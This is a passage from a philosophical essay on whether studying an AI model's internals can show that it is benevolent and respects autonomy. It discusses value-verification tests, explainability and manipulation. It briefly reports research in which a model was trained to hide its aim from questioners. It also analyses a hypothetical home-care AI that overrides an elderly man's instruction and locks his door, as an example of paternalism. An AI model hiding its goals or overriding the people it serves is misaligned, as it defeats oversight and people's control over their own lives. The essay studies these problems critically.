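The model's responses don't rule out the opposite explanation, because a model that aimed to avoid rewards but was perfectly bad at it would respond in the same way. We still have to assume that a system aims at whatever it reliably steers towards. That assumption seems fair, but no further measurement of the network would supply it.

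It is harder to tell whether a system pursues something for its own sake or as a means to something else. The shopkeeper tries to charge fair prices, and a scan of his brain might show this, but he does it for profit. Researchers might likewise find that a medical model represents the patient's recovery and chooses advice that promotes it, but only because doctors approve of recovery. They would have to test the two aims separately, for example by strengthening the model's representation of the doctor's disapproval, leaving its representation of the patient's condition unchanged, and checking whether it still gives the warning. If it did, they would have good evidence that the model doesn't give warnings of that kind just to win approval. To call the model benevolent, they would also have to assume that it would still put the patient first when more was at stake.

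A network may also have no separate part that holds its aims. "It wants patients to recover" could be a fair summary of thousands of small tendencies, but one that exists only in the mind of the person describing the model. This would not trouble Dennett, but an auditor could not locate the aim inside the network.

Research on language models is far from settling these questions. Auditors have found a planted aim, but none of the audits in the previous section identified a lasting aim that had emerged on its own.

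### When reading a system's aims is enough

Premise 3 holds for some systems. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) set out to design a "driver's test" for robots, a short set of questions that a robot can pass only if it shares a particular person's values. Their strongest results are for robots whose values take a simple form, in which the value of an outcome is a weighted sum of its features.

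Suppose that an outcome has two features. The first is 1 if the agent does its task and 0 if it doesn't. The second is 1 if the agent overrides the user and 0 if it doesn't. The user's weights are (1, −3), so she values the outcomes as follows:

- doing the task without overriding her: 1
- leaving the task undone: 0
- doing the task by overriding her: 1 − 3 = −2

To agree with her on two comparisons, an agent with weights (a, b) must prefer doing the task to leaving it undone, so a > 0, and must prefer leaving it undone to doing it by overriding her, so a + b < 0.

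An agent with weights (2, −5) passes both comparisons. It prefers doing the task by a margin of 2, and prefers leaving the task undone to overriding the user by a margin of 0 − (2 − 5) = 3. An agent with weights (1, −0.5) passes the first comparison by a margin of 1 but fails the second, because 0 − (1 − 0.5) = −0.5. It dislikes overriding the user, but not enough to give up the task. Someone who knew only that its weight on overriding the user was negative might have found that reassuring.

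Any agent that passes both comparisons also ranks the fourth outcome, in which it overrides the user and still doesn't do the task, below the other three, as she does. The two comparisons therefore determine the order of all four outcomes, even if the agent's weights differ from the user's.

Passing the test doesn't settle what the agent will do when it is uncertain. Suppose a plan is sure to complete the task but has a 35 per cent chance of overriding the user. By her weights the plan is worth 1 − 3 × 0.35 = −0.05, so she would rather leave the task undone. An agent with the weights (2, −5) passes the test, but by its weights the plan is worth 2 − 5 × 0.35 = 0.25, so it would go ahead. The test needs another comparison if plans like this are possible.

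Brown and colleagues deal with this by generating the comparisons from the environment in which the robot will work. For each situation, they take an action that is best by the person's weights and one that isn't, and calculate how much of each feature the robot can expect to follow from each action. If Φ(best) and Φ(worse) are these expected amounts and w is the list of the robot's weights, the robot must satisfy

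w · (Φ(best) − Φ(worse)) > 0

for every such pair. The dot means multiplying each difference by its weight and adding up the results. Brown and colleagues prove that a rational robot that satisfies all these conditions will never choose an action that the person's own weights count against. The inequality has to be strict, because a robot whose weights were all zero would otherwise pass, and such a robot could do anything.

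This verifies values, but only for the environment that generated the comparisons. Kant's shopkeeper could pass the test while caring only about profit. Suppose the tester cares only about honesty. An honest sale earns the shopkeeper 5, while cheating a regular customer earns 8 on the day and loses 20 in later business, a total of −12. He therefore prefers honesty by a margin of 17 and agrees with the tester about every regular customer. Cheating a tourist earns 8 and loses him no later business, so he prefers it by a margin of 3. He would pass a test generated from a shop without tourists. Someone who could read his weights would see the problem at once, because his weight on honesty is zero.

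Brown and colleagues prove that a tester can check whether a rational robot is aligned with human values across an unlimited range of environments by watching it in two specially designed ones. But the tester has to know the robot's complete policy in both, and the proof applies only to environments with the same possible states and human values.

A tester who can't read the weights may still work them out. If our first agent reports that doing the task is worth 2 and that doing it by overriding the user is worth −3, its weights must be 2 for the task and −5 for overriding the user. The tester can also ask which of two courses of action the robot prefers. In small simulated grids, tests that used the weights or these preferences made no mistakes. Watching what a robot does can't give an exact result, because a robot that chooses at random between a right and a wrong action has about a 1 in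 1,000 chance of passing ten tests in a row.

### Which assumptions fail for language models

The example depends on four assumptions, and a trained language model like Meditron gives us little reason to accept any of them.

- The agent has explicit aims that someone can read. Nobody wrote weights for "task done" and "user overridden" into Meditron. Developers who train a model with a reward model could inspect that, but they would learn what the training encouraged, which may differ from what the trained model aims at. The market rewarded the shopkeeper for honesty without making him care about it.
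- The agent and the user have the right features in common. Brown and colleagues call this their biggest assumption, though they point out that the features can be complicated and that a robot could learn them. A network might contain something that responds when the model ignores a "stop" command but not when it talks the user out of giving one. A large negative weight on that feature would do little to protect her.
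- The tester knows the human weights. Most people couldn't state theirs, so Brown and colleagues also tried building tests from people's choices. In a driving simulation with an artificial "human", the best tests were always right, and one of these needed only six questions. A pilot study with choices by real people produced a test that was right 72 per cent of the time. Choices can also mislead, as Armstrong and Mindermann observe, since someone may buy a product because of a manipulative advertisement.
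- The agent plans competently. Brown and colleagues assume that a robot always takes the action that is best by its own weights, which removes the ambiguity between planner and reward. Language models make mistakes, and their answers can change when someone rewords a question.

These failures don't have to be permanent. A developer could build a system that chooses its actions using a reward function that people can read, as some robots and game-playing programs do. The test could be very informative for such a system, though the features and the planner would still need checking.

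The proof requires an agent's answers about its preferences to come from the same values that determine what it does. A language model can answer such questions in plain English, but its answers are also products of its training and may not meet that requirement. Marks and colleagues trained a model, without much difficulty, to hide its aim from anyone who asked.

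## Judging whether its aims and effects are good

Suppose auditors overcame these difficulties and proved that Meditron aims to keep every patient alive as long as possible. Many people would admire that aim, but a hospice nurse might find it alarming, because some of her patients would rather have a shorter life than another round of chemotherapy. She and the admirers agree about what the model aims at, so learning more about the network would not settle their disagreement.

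Premise 4 is that people know which aims and effects are good. The argument depends on it even for small mechanisms. If researchers found the circuit that makes a model refuse certain requests, they could strengthen or weaken it, but they would still have to decide what the model should refuse. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) also separates shaping how models operate, which researchers hope interpretability tools will help them do, from choosing the values or principles to aim for. At present, the companies that build the models choose these by writing policies and training the models to follow them.

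### An argument that explanations are redundant

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that explanations of machine learning are useful only to people who don't need machine learning. He thinks the purpose of requiring explanations is to keep humans in control. A loan officer needs to know which considerations counted against an applicant in order to decide whether to accept, challenge or overrule a program's refusal. A description of the program's arithmetic won't help her. Nor will an assurance that the program is usually right, just as being the best heart surgeon in the world doesn't excuse leaving a sponge inside a patient.

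The argument has four steps:

1. When a decision could seriously harm someone, a person must be able to check the considerations behind it.
2. That person can check them only if she knows which considerations are acceptable for such a decision.
3. If she knows which considerations are acceptable, programmers can write them into an ordinary program with rules that people can read.
4. Once they have the ordinary program, they have no need for machine learning.

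Robbins compares this to the rule in Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*. An insane airman may stop flying bombing missions if he asks to, but asking proves that he is sane.

Suppose a program refuses a loan and explains that the applicant is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. The loan officer can see that these are terrible reasons. If the program approves another loan because the applicant has few debts and a high income compared with his rent, she can see that the reasons are good. But Robbins says that she could then have asked for a program that considers only debts, income and rent. By contrast, if a program explained every brush stroke of a modern painting, nobody could use the explanation to accept or reject a stroke, because people don't agree on what justifies one.

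He concludes that people should use ordinary, readable programs for decisions that require an explanation and keep machine learning for decisions that don't.

### Recognising a bad reason without a list

The argument wrongly assumes that people who can judge considerations can also write them down. In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) points out that we can tell whether someone drives well, and whether they made a decision for appropriate reasons, but struggle to describe fully how we drive. Engineers turned to machine learning because exact rules for abilities like this are so difficult to write. So a person may be able to evaluate an explanation without being able to write a program that replaces the model.

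The organ-allocation rule that penalises drivers of red sports cars is another counterexample. Nobody drawing up principles for allocating organs would think to include "ignore the colour of the patient's car", and nobody could list everything that is irrelevant to a transplant. Yet anyone who reads the clause about the car knows at once that it shouldn't be there.

People may also know all the acceptable considerations without knowing how much weight each deserves. *Justifiability and AI* gives the example of a law school that has agreed to consider only college grades and the score on an admission test. Suppose Ann has 90 out of 100 for grades and 60 for the test, while Ben has 65 and 80. If the two count equally, Ann wins by 75 to 72.5. If the test counts for 60 per cent, Ben wins by 74 to 72. A machine learning system could use the records of past students to work out which weighting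 best predicts success.

Robbins could reply that programmers can then copy the weights into an ordinary program. He says something similar about discoveries. If a diagnostic program relied on the exact colour of a patient's eyes, doctors couldn't tell straight away whether that was a good reason. But researchers could test whether eye colour predicts the disease, and programmers could add it to the rules if it did. This works for eye colour and for two scores, but not for a model with thousands of inputs that affect one another, because the copied rules would be as hard to read as the model.

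Robbins later made a better objection in *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (2025). He argues that many of the patterns that machine learning finds can't be put into words. Even if a lender withholds applicants' race from a program, the program may learn a combination of other details that closely tracks race, without anyone knowing. A loan officer would reject an explanation that mentioned race, and perhaps one that mentioned a postcode, but she would probably see nothing wrong with one that combined shopping hours, type of phone and number of previous addresses.

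People can therefore recognise a bad consideration when they can put it into words and already understand why it matters. That is enough to keep explanations from being redundant, because catching even some bad reasons is useful. Premise 4 requires much more, because anyone who certifies a system as benevolent has to recognise every bad aim that matters. None of these objections refutes the second step of the argument. The loan officer can't get her standard for judging reasons from the explanation itself.

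### Which decisions need a reason

Robbins also argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but doesn't mind if she can't say why she suddenly started dancing. He thinks requiring AI to be "explicable" in general is as odd as requiring it of children.

One of Robbins's examples is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. A rule against unexplained AI would forbid it. Robbins says the program can't cause harm, because if it misses a cardiac arrest the caller is no worse off than without it. In a footnote he acknowledges a worry that operators might come to assume a caller is fine whenever the program is silent. If they did, people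 could die as a result. So we can't always tell from what a program does which decisions are risky, because the risk also depends on how people respond to it.

For a model like Meditron, it makes sense to focus on decisions, because the same model might suggest a title for a leaflet and recommend stopping a heart drug, and only the recommendation calls for reasons. But benevolence is a property of the system. A hospital could get a good reason for every important decision it made with Meditron's help and still not know what the model would do in a new situation.

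### Reasons that explain and reasons that justify

In *Justifiability and AI*, Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and Julian Savulescu argue that people affected by a decision need a justification for it more than an explanation of how a machine reached it. They distinguish motivating reasons, which explain why someone acted, from normative reasons, which justify the action. In their example, John fears he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. This motivating reason fully explains his donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting other patients at risk. To see this, we need to know that it is wrong to endanger strangers for convenience, which we can't learn by studying John's mind.

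Babic, Cohen and Savulescu want people to assess AI roughly as an appeal court assesses a trial judge. The court asks whether the reasons in the written judgment are sound, and doesn't try to discover what really moved the judge.

Two medical cases are meant to show that explanations are beside the point. In the first, a program predicts when a patient will die. It is based on a real system from Stanford that predicts death within the next 3 to 12 months. Suppose the prediction is accurate and someone can explain exactly how the program arrived at it. The doctor still has to decide whether to tell the patient, and that depends on her dignity, her autonomy and what the news would do to the rest of her life.

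In the second case, a program ranks 100 patients who are waiting for a kidney. Fifty are Black, in good health and between 21 and 30 years old. The other fifty are White, in poor health and between 51 and 60. The program gives the first 50 places to the White patients, and a Black patient called Tom comes 57th. It is hard to justify this ranking morally by need, the chance of a successful transplant or the years of life each patient would gain. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu consider the possible defence that the hospital drew lots. They think a lottery might be a fair way to distribute scarce vaccines in an emergency but seems wrong for organs in ordinary circumstances.

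The lottery defence also reveals a weakness in their position. A fair lottery would put all the White patients first about once in 10²⁹ draws, so Tom would want proof that a lottery actually produced the ranking. A good argument for lotteries wouldn't provide that proof. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu concede a similar point about appeal courts, where evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would matter however sound the written reasons were.

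They conclude that for people to trust a model nobody understands, it must be reliable and someone must give an acceptable ethical case for how its expected benefits and harms are distributed among people. This could be a good standard for a hospital deciding whether to use Meditron, but it can't establish that Meditron is benevolent, because benevolence depends on motivating reasons and their account sets those aside. They write that machines generally have no readily discernible motivations and are "only useful or not useful".

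### Judging a system by its results

Other philosophers also deny that people need to understand a system, but rely more on its record. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, describes an older ideal in which an expert system justifies its advice by citing known causes and medical principles. He argues that doctors often fall short of this ideal. In a passage quoted by Buijsman, he notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that it remains uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors had evidence that these drugs helped, while some treatments based on persuasive theories turned out to harm patients. London concludes that it is a mistake to prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one in such fields, because the less accurate system will miss more diseases.

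Durán and Jongsma (2021) hold that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produces them. Reliability, in their sense, requires more than a high test score. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might score well but still fail their standard, because experts have no reason to think that faces indicate criminality. Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations can make an opaque system transparent. If we use a tool to explain why a model refused a loan, we need a reason to believe the explanation, then a reason to believe that reason, and so on. Buijsman replies that the regress can stop early. If the explanation is that the applicant would have got the loan with an extra €200 a month, the lender can add that amount and run the model again to check.

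A system's results are often better evidence of discrimination than an explanation of how it works. Krishnan (2020), again as Buijsman reports, argues that people can detect bias by comparing a system's outcomes for different groups, without knowing how it works. Robbins gives an example that supports her argument, a program for identifying cancerous moles that did worse on dark skin. The program didn't use skin colour as a reason, so a list of its reasons wouldn't have revealed the problem, but comparing its mistakes on light and dark skin would.

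Buijsman argues against the comparison with drugs that lithium is a treatment, whereas a medical model helps to choose the treatment. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still say why she prescribed it, perhaps because it helped patients with similar symptoms in trials, and a colleague can question her reasoning. So the comparison is imperfect, but London could reply that a doctor may also follow a model because it did well in trials.

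The difference matters more for unusual patients. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows that kidney disease makes it more dangerous, so she can recognise some of the patients to whom the trial results don't apply. Buijsman notes that software can flag cases unlike those a model learned from, but it can't distinguish those the model handles sensibly from those it gets badly wrong.

### When people act on the output

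Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, goes further and challenges the reliability view even if only outcomes matter. A model's accuracy is not the same as the accuracy of the decisions people make with it, because people may reject good advice or follow bad advice, and experiments have found both.

Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis in 90 of 100 cases. A doctor using it wrongly rejects 20 of those 90 diagnoses and corrects 4 of the model's 10 mistakes, so she gets 70 + 4 = 74 cases right. If she would have got 78 right on her own, using the model has made her less accurate, even though the model is more accurate than she is.

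Mistakes are also harder to correct when nobody knows the reasons for a decision. A person can't challenge the reasoning behind a refusal without knowing what it was. A developer who can't find the cause of an error may not be able to prevent the next one. Testing a model's accuracy when a hospital starts using it wouldn't measure either problem, though both affect how well patients do over the years.

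This argument has limits, which Buijsman acknowledges. If an opaque system leads to better results in spite of these problems, then someone who cares only about results has no objection to it. Present methods of explanation also often fail to help people use a system well. So he doesn't conclude that every AI system must be explainable. He concludes that people must be able to explain the final decision, and gives three examples of how they could do so with the help of a system that nobody can explain:

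- A system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests. It doesn't say whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor decides that from the test results, which she understands.
- In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system each examined the images independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either suspected cancer, the woman went for further tests.
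- An insurer's system pays straightforward claims automatically. An employee examines the rest without help from AI, so a person can explain every rejection.

These are sensible arrangements, and they avoid the choice between banning opaque systems and obeying them. But a system can influence a decision in ways that don't appear in the explanation for that decision. Suppose the sepsis system tended not to suggest an expensive test for patients with poor insurance. The doctor would understand the results behind each diagnosis and could defend it to any colleague, because the fault would lie in the tests that nobody ordered. Someone might find the fault by comparing the suggestions for different groups of patients, as Krishnan recommends, but not by asking doctors to explain their diagnoses.

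### What a record of success leaves undecided

Even a perfect record of good results would not show that a system is benevolent, because the system might resemble Kant's shopkeeper, who was honest for the sake of profit. Anyone compiling such a record would also first have to decide what counts as a good result.

Robbins distinguishes outputs that people can verify from those they can't. If a program classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it was right. If it recommends a chess move, the rest of the game will provide some evidence. If it rates someone as a good candidate for a job, no test will show whether it was right. The person might do well in the job, but somebody else might have done better. Members of hiring committees can reasonably disagree about what makes a candidate good, and they have to resolve that disagreement.

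Values affect the record even when a biopsy can check each answer. Suppose two programs screen the same 10,000 women, 60 of whom have breast cancer.

| | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 54 | 6 | 600 | 93.9% |
| Program B | 48 | 12 | 200 | 97.9% |

Program B is more accurate, but it misses six more cancers than Program A. Program A raises 400 more false alarms, or about 67 for each extra cancer it finds. Which program is better depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed cancer. More screening would give better estimates of the numbers in the table, but we would still have to decide how to weigh the two kinds of error.

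Medical advice can be even harder to score. A seriously ill patient might have two options. Treatment A would give her 12 months of life at half her normal quality of life, and treatment B would give her 8 months at 80 per cent. Health economists often multiply the length of life by its quality, which gives 12 × 0.5 = 6 for A and 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 for B. A model that recommended B to all such patients would be right every time by that measure, but wrong every time if success meant living longer. If this patient's first grandchild is due in ten months, she may want A so that she can meet the child, and neither measure takes that reason into account.

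People agree about many outcomes. Almost everyone thinks it is bad to recommend a lethal dose to a patient with a headache, so a record of how rarely a model does that is good evidence about one kind of harm. But a benevolent adviser has to promote someone's good as well as avoid obvious harm, and people don't agree about what promoting someone's good involves.

Researchers who try to give AI systems human values haven't settled what those values are. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) analyses 94 papers on alignment and reports that the field has paid too little attention to what human values are and whose values should count. OpenAI and Anthropic have experimented with public deliberation about values, but according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, neither has fully built the results into its models. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu doubt that counting opinions could be enough,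 since slavery was wrong however many people supported it. They recommend comparing moral theories, principles and public intuitions, and adjusting each in light of the others until they fit together. This is a reasonable method, but two thoughtful groups could use it and reach different answers.

When no result can show whether a decision was good, people have to judge the considerations behind it, so they need a true explanation more than they would for the diagnosis of a mole. Robbins doubts that they can get one. He compares the usual explanation tools to an outside committee that guesses why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to its members. The comparison is fair for LIME and SHAP, which don't use the model's internals. Mechanistic research is more like reading part of the hiring committee's minutes. We might learn that the members cared about the candidate's accent,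 which we could object to. We might also learn that they valued experience over originality, and then we would have to argue among ourselves about which matters more.

It would be simpler to explain to the patient what each of the two treatments offers and ask her which she prefers, as a good doctor would.

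## What respect for autonomy requires

A doctor who asks a patient which treatment she prefers learns about the patient's values and leaves the decision with her. Premise 5 is that facts about an AI system determine whether it respects people's autonomy in this way. If so, someone who knew everything about Meditron's internals could tell whether it respects its users' autonomy.

Policy documents disagree about what respecting autonomy involves. As Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, points out, some ask for protection from manipulation and others for human control over decisions. Rules that protect voters from manipulative advertising do nothing for a passenger who can't tell a driverless car to stop. Between them, philosophers have described at least four requirements:

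- People can delegate a decision to a machine and take it back.
- Nobody manipulates them.
- They act on values and beliefs that are their own, and they have real options to choose from.
- They know enough to plan around the decisions that others make about them, and to contest those decisions.

### Delegating a decision and taking it back

Floridi and Cowls propose a "decide-to-delegate" model. People may hand a decision to a machine for a good reason, for instance because it does the job better, but they choose which decisions to hand over and can always take them back.

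Complete knowledge of a model would answer part of the question of whether it respects human autonomy. Suppose a hospital lets a model set the dose of a blood thinner, and a doctor can switch the model off. Someone who understood the software completely could tell whether the switch works and whether the model would ever try to talk the doctor out of using it.

Understanding how a dosing model works wouldn't show whether a doctor is in a position to override it. She may have eight minutes for each patient, while the hospital requires a written justification for every override, which takes her fifteen minutes to write. If the model has set every dose for ten years, she may no longer know how to set one herself. Prunkl lists this loss of competence among the threats to autonomy. At another hospital, where doctors have more time and regularly set doses by hand, the same model would leave them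 in control.

### A guardian that people fully understand

A hypothetical AI system looks after an elderly man called Henrik in his home. Auditors have established beyond doubt that its only aim is his long life and good health. Henrik likes to climb a steep staircase to his workshop. One winter the system works out that he is likely to fall, so it locks the workshop door. When he tells it to open the door, it explains the danger truthfully and kindly but keeps the door locked.

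The guardian is benevolent, because it aims at Henrik's good, but it doesn't respect his autonomy. So proving that a system is benevolent doesn't prove that it respects autonomy. Philosophers call this kind of well-meant interference paternalism. Prunkl thought in 2022 that fully paternalistic AI was mostly a matter for the future, though people had already raised concerns about paternalism in health apps.

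Even a truly benevolent guardian that sees running his own life as part of Henrik's good could still lock the door. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, quoted in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), gives examples of this kind of good when he says he wants to choose his own furniture and write his own lectures, even if a decorator or a talented student might do it better. Suppose the guardian values a year of healthy life at 10 and Henrik's control over his own stairs this winter at 3, and expects the lock to gain him half a healthy year. The gain of 5 is larger than the loss of 3, so it overrides him. To respect his autonomy, it would have to treat his refusal as a limit on what it may do for him, not just as a loss to weigh.

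Anyone who audits the guardian's aims can predict that it will override Henrik. But whether this respects his autonomy also depends on facts about him. If he had asked the system in the autumn to keep the door locked in icy weather, however much he complained, locking it would carry out his own decision. The system might have a record of the request, but not of whether his children had pressed him to make it. Floridi and Cowls would presumably object that he could no longer take the delegation back. We would then have to decide whether respecting Henrik means following what he said in the autumn or what he says now, which we could not settle by auditing the guardian.

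### Hidden influence and open influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Someone who persuades us offers reasons we can think about, and someone who coerces us removes our other options, but in both cases we usually know what is happening. When someone manipulates us, we aren't aware of their influence and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting us.

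Their examples of manipulation include a psychiatrist who shows advertisements to people suspected of having depression, at the times of day when they probably feel worst. By contrast, a doctor who puts contact details on a health website isn't manipulating anyone.

Manipulation does harm even when it is well meant. Someone who secretly manipulates a friend into eating better and exercising may make him healthier, but the friend no longer understands why he acts as he does. Susser and colleagues think manipulation always harms a person's decision-making, though its benefits might occasionally justify it, such as when nothing else would save a person's life.

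Looking inside a model could provide strong evidence of manipulation. If researchers found that an advertising system detects signs of depression and uses them to time its messages, most people would accept that it exploits a weakness. But whether the influence is hidden depends partly on the person. A shopper who has worked in marketing may see through a countdown clock that hurries her neighbour into buying. People also stop noticing technology as they get used to it, so an influence that was obvious in the first week may be hidden by the sixth month, even if the program hasn't changed.

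Disclosing an influence may leave it just as effective. An exercise app could tell a user that it is about to mention his daughter because people like him run more when they feel guilty about their families, and that a shoe company pays for the message. He could understand all this, and still feel guilty and go for a run. Susser and colleagues say that telling people they are targets isn't enough to neutralise manipulation, because they also need to know who is behind it, what the strategy is and why. The app has disclosed all three, so on their definition it isn't manipulating him, even though he ran because it made him feel guilty.

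The philosopher Michael Klenk would classify the app differently. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he argues that manipulation is sometimes overt and is distinguished by carelessness. He later renamed this indifference, because "careless" suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan meticulously. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he describes manipulators as choosing their methods without aiming to reveal reasons to people. The app mentions the daughter because guilt is effective, and it would mention the user's horoscope if that worked better. It can therefore be manipulative however much it discloses.

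How much auditors can settle by examining the model depends on which of these definitions they use. If manipulation has to be hidden, they must find out what users notice. If manipulation is indifference to reasons, they need to know why the model picks one message over another, and its internals could help a great deal. Auditors could also test the app with a user whose blood pressure is already low and see whether it still urges him to run to lower it.

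Susser and colleagues also require manipulation to be intentional, and a language model may not have intentions. One solution is to look for the intention in the company that built the app. Another is to drop the requirement. The blog post *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* does this and focuses instead on influence that isn't accidental.

*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether a manipulative technology reduces autonomy. The runner, for instance, may give in to a little guilt on Tuesday evenings and otherwise live exactly as he wants. If the paper is right, auditors who found a manipulative mechanism inside a model would still have to study the people it influenced to learn whether they had lost autonomy.

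### The same reminder for two drivers

Prunkl divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. People have authenticity when their beliefs, values and motives are their own, not the result of manipulation or other distorting influences. They have agency when they can act on those beliefs and values, which requires meaningful options.

Susser and colleagues describe a practice that shows why authenticity is hard to judge by examining a program. When Uber drivers tried to leave the app, it reminded them of their progress towards an earnings goal. At nine in the evening, two hypothetical drivers, Amina and Joe, see the same reminder that they have earned $180 of their $200 goal. Amina set the goal that morning because her rent is due, and she wanted a reminder because she tends to give up early. Joe's goal is a round number that the app suggested. He is tired and had decided to go home. Both drive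 for another hour.

The reminder helps Amina carry out her own plan, but it replaces Joe's judgement about when to stop with a target he never cared about. Someone who understood the program completely would learn only that it sends this message to any driver who tries to leave within $30 of a goal. Engineers could help by making the program record who set each goal, but Amina might have changed her mind since the morning, and Joe might turn out to be glad of the money.

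Drawing on the philosopher John Christman, Prunkl suggests that a decision is authentic if the person wouldn't feel alienated from it after thinking about it critically. She concludes that observing users' behaviour isn't enough to tell whether their decisions are authentic, and that we need to test whether they endorse those decisions when they have a chance to reflect.

This test is better than watching the drivers, but some influences could pass it. Prunkl herself warns that people adapt their preferences to the options in front of them, and that recommendation systems may encourage this. A man who has seen little but action films for ten years because a program kept recommending them may sincerely endorse his taste for them, even though the program has shaped the standards by which he judges that taste.

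People's agency can depend on how many organisations use the same program. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects 10 per cent of well-qualified applicants and always gives the same application the same answer. If ten employers used ten different programs with this error rate, and the programs made their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten would reject a well-qualified applicant would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten employers used the same program, they would all reject the same tenth of well-qualified applicants, even though the program's parameters would be the same as when only one employer used it.

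### When people need to know how a system decides

So far, knowledge of the model has settled only part of each question. But there is a strong case that people can't be autonomous without some of this knowledge.

One reason is that someone who delegates a decision to a machine without knowing how it would act hasn't really chosen what will happen. A patient who lets a model select her treatment may not know that it always selects the one offering the longest survival, however painful. If so, she has authorised something she might have refused. She can usually assume that a doctor shares her sense of what matters in an illness, or at least knows to ask, but she has no comparable grounds for assuming this about a model.

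Respect for autonomy also requires that people be able to plan their lives. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, imagines that every application for a government job goes through a program called GOV-1. No team of people or other programs could choose better candidates. The program isn't biased, the government answers for its mistakes, and rejected applicants can have another system reconsider them. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the information in an application. A student who wants to work for the government can't tell whether to aim for high grades or a place on an international exchange, or whether to leave the student union to take an extra maths course. She also can't judge how much family life or sitar practice is worth giving up for the job. The example is persuasive because the student has less control over her life even though the program meets almost every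 demand of people who care only about reliability.

People also need to know the reasons for a decision in order to object to it. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that they have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to tell decision-makers what they want the rules to be, adapt their behaviour to the rules, and have mistakes or unfairness put right. She thinks this interest is especially important when institutions have power over people who can't realistically avoid them. For example, from 2009 Washington, D.C., evaluated its teachers with a private company's complex model, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why.

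People may need an explanation of a decision to contest it, even if they have evidence that it was unfair. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs that involved personality tests. Every employer rejected him, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw that the tests might be discriminatory and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family and would not have known what to make of a red score. To contest the decision, they would need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job.

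*No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases decision-makers don't owe people an explanation. But an explanation of GOV-1 would make it easier for the student to plan, whether or not anyone owed her one.

A rejected job applicant needs to know which changes to an application reliably change the result, for instance that hardly anyone without a degree gets a job. Vaassen points out that it could be true that her application activated node 64879508, which activated one node and inhibited another, but that knowing this would be no use to her. Telling her the smallest change that would have succeeded isn't enough either, because what counts as small depends on her circumstances, such as whether she could more easily move house or earn more.

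Vredenburgh likewise thinks that a high-level description of the rules is usually enough. She gives the example of a program that the Australian government used to find people who had received too much in benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claimed benefits. The program would count her as earning $1,000 every fortnight, and the government would demand money back. Anyone who knows the rule can see the mistake without reading the code.

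Interpretability research could still help indirectly, because a simple rule is useful only if the system actually follows it. For neural networks, Vredenburgh relies on techniques that fit a simpler set of rules to the network's behaviour, and she considers such explanations possible and inexpensive. Vaassen is more cautious. He thinks it is still an open question whether these techniques reliably give the right explanation, and he wants someone to investigate this for each important use. His caution seems justified, because methods like LIME and SHAP can easily mislead. Researchers who examined GOV-1's internals might discover that it doesn't follow its published rules, which would matter a great deal to a student who had planned three years around them.

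### Trust for the applicant, control for the loan officer

Cheon argues that explanations serve different purposes for two groups. People who use a system to make decisions, such as loan officers, need explanations for the sake of their own autonomy, so that they can accept, change or reject its recommendations. People who are subject to the decisions, such as loan applicants, need explanations so that their trust is warranted. An explanation that is enough for one group may be useless to the other.

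In the account Cheon adopts, trustworthiness requires competence and responsiveness. A babysitter is trustworthy if she can look after the children and treats the parents' reliance on her as a compelling reason to do it. Cheon holds that a machine can be competent but not responsive, so people can properly trust only a larger arrangement that includes the machine, its designers, its operators and the institutions that check it. Even Cheon, who defends explicability, therefore thinks that examining the machine alone can't establish that it deserves trust.

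The division between the two groups is too neat, however. The student who hopes for a government job is subject to GOV-1's decisions, and she lacks control over her own plans. She would lack that control even if she trusted GOV-1 completely and was right to. Cheon might reply that nobody can have good grounds for trusting an opaque system, but having such grounds would not give the student control over her plans. People subject to decisions need autonomy as well as grounds for trust, and in medicine the patient is often both the person affected and the person who makes the final choice.

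### Studying the system together with its users

A natural reply is that premise 5 fails only because it defines the system too narrowly. Cheon and Buijsman both recommend judging AI as part of a socio-technical system, which includes the people and institutions around it. Facts about this larger system include whether an insurer will pay only for what Meditron recommends, who set Joe's goal, and how many employers use the same hiring program.

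This change makes the premise much more plausible. Auditors could read the insurer's contracts, time how long it takes a doctor to override a dose, and ask drivers whether they were glad they had stayed on the road. They might also discover things no user had noticed.

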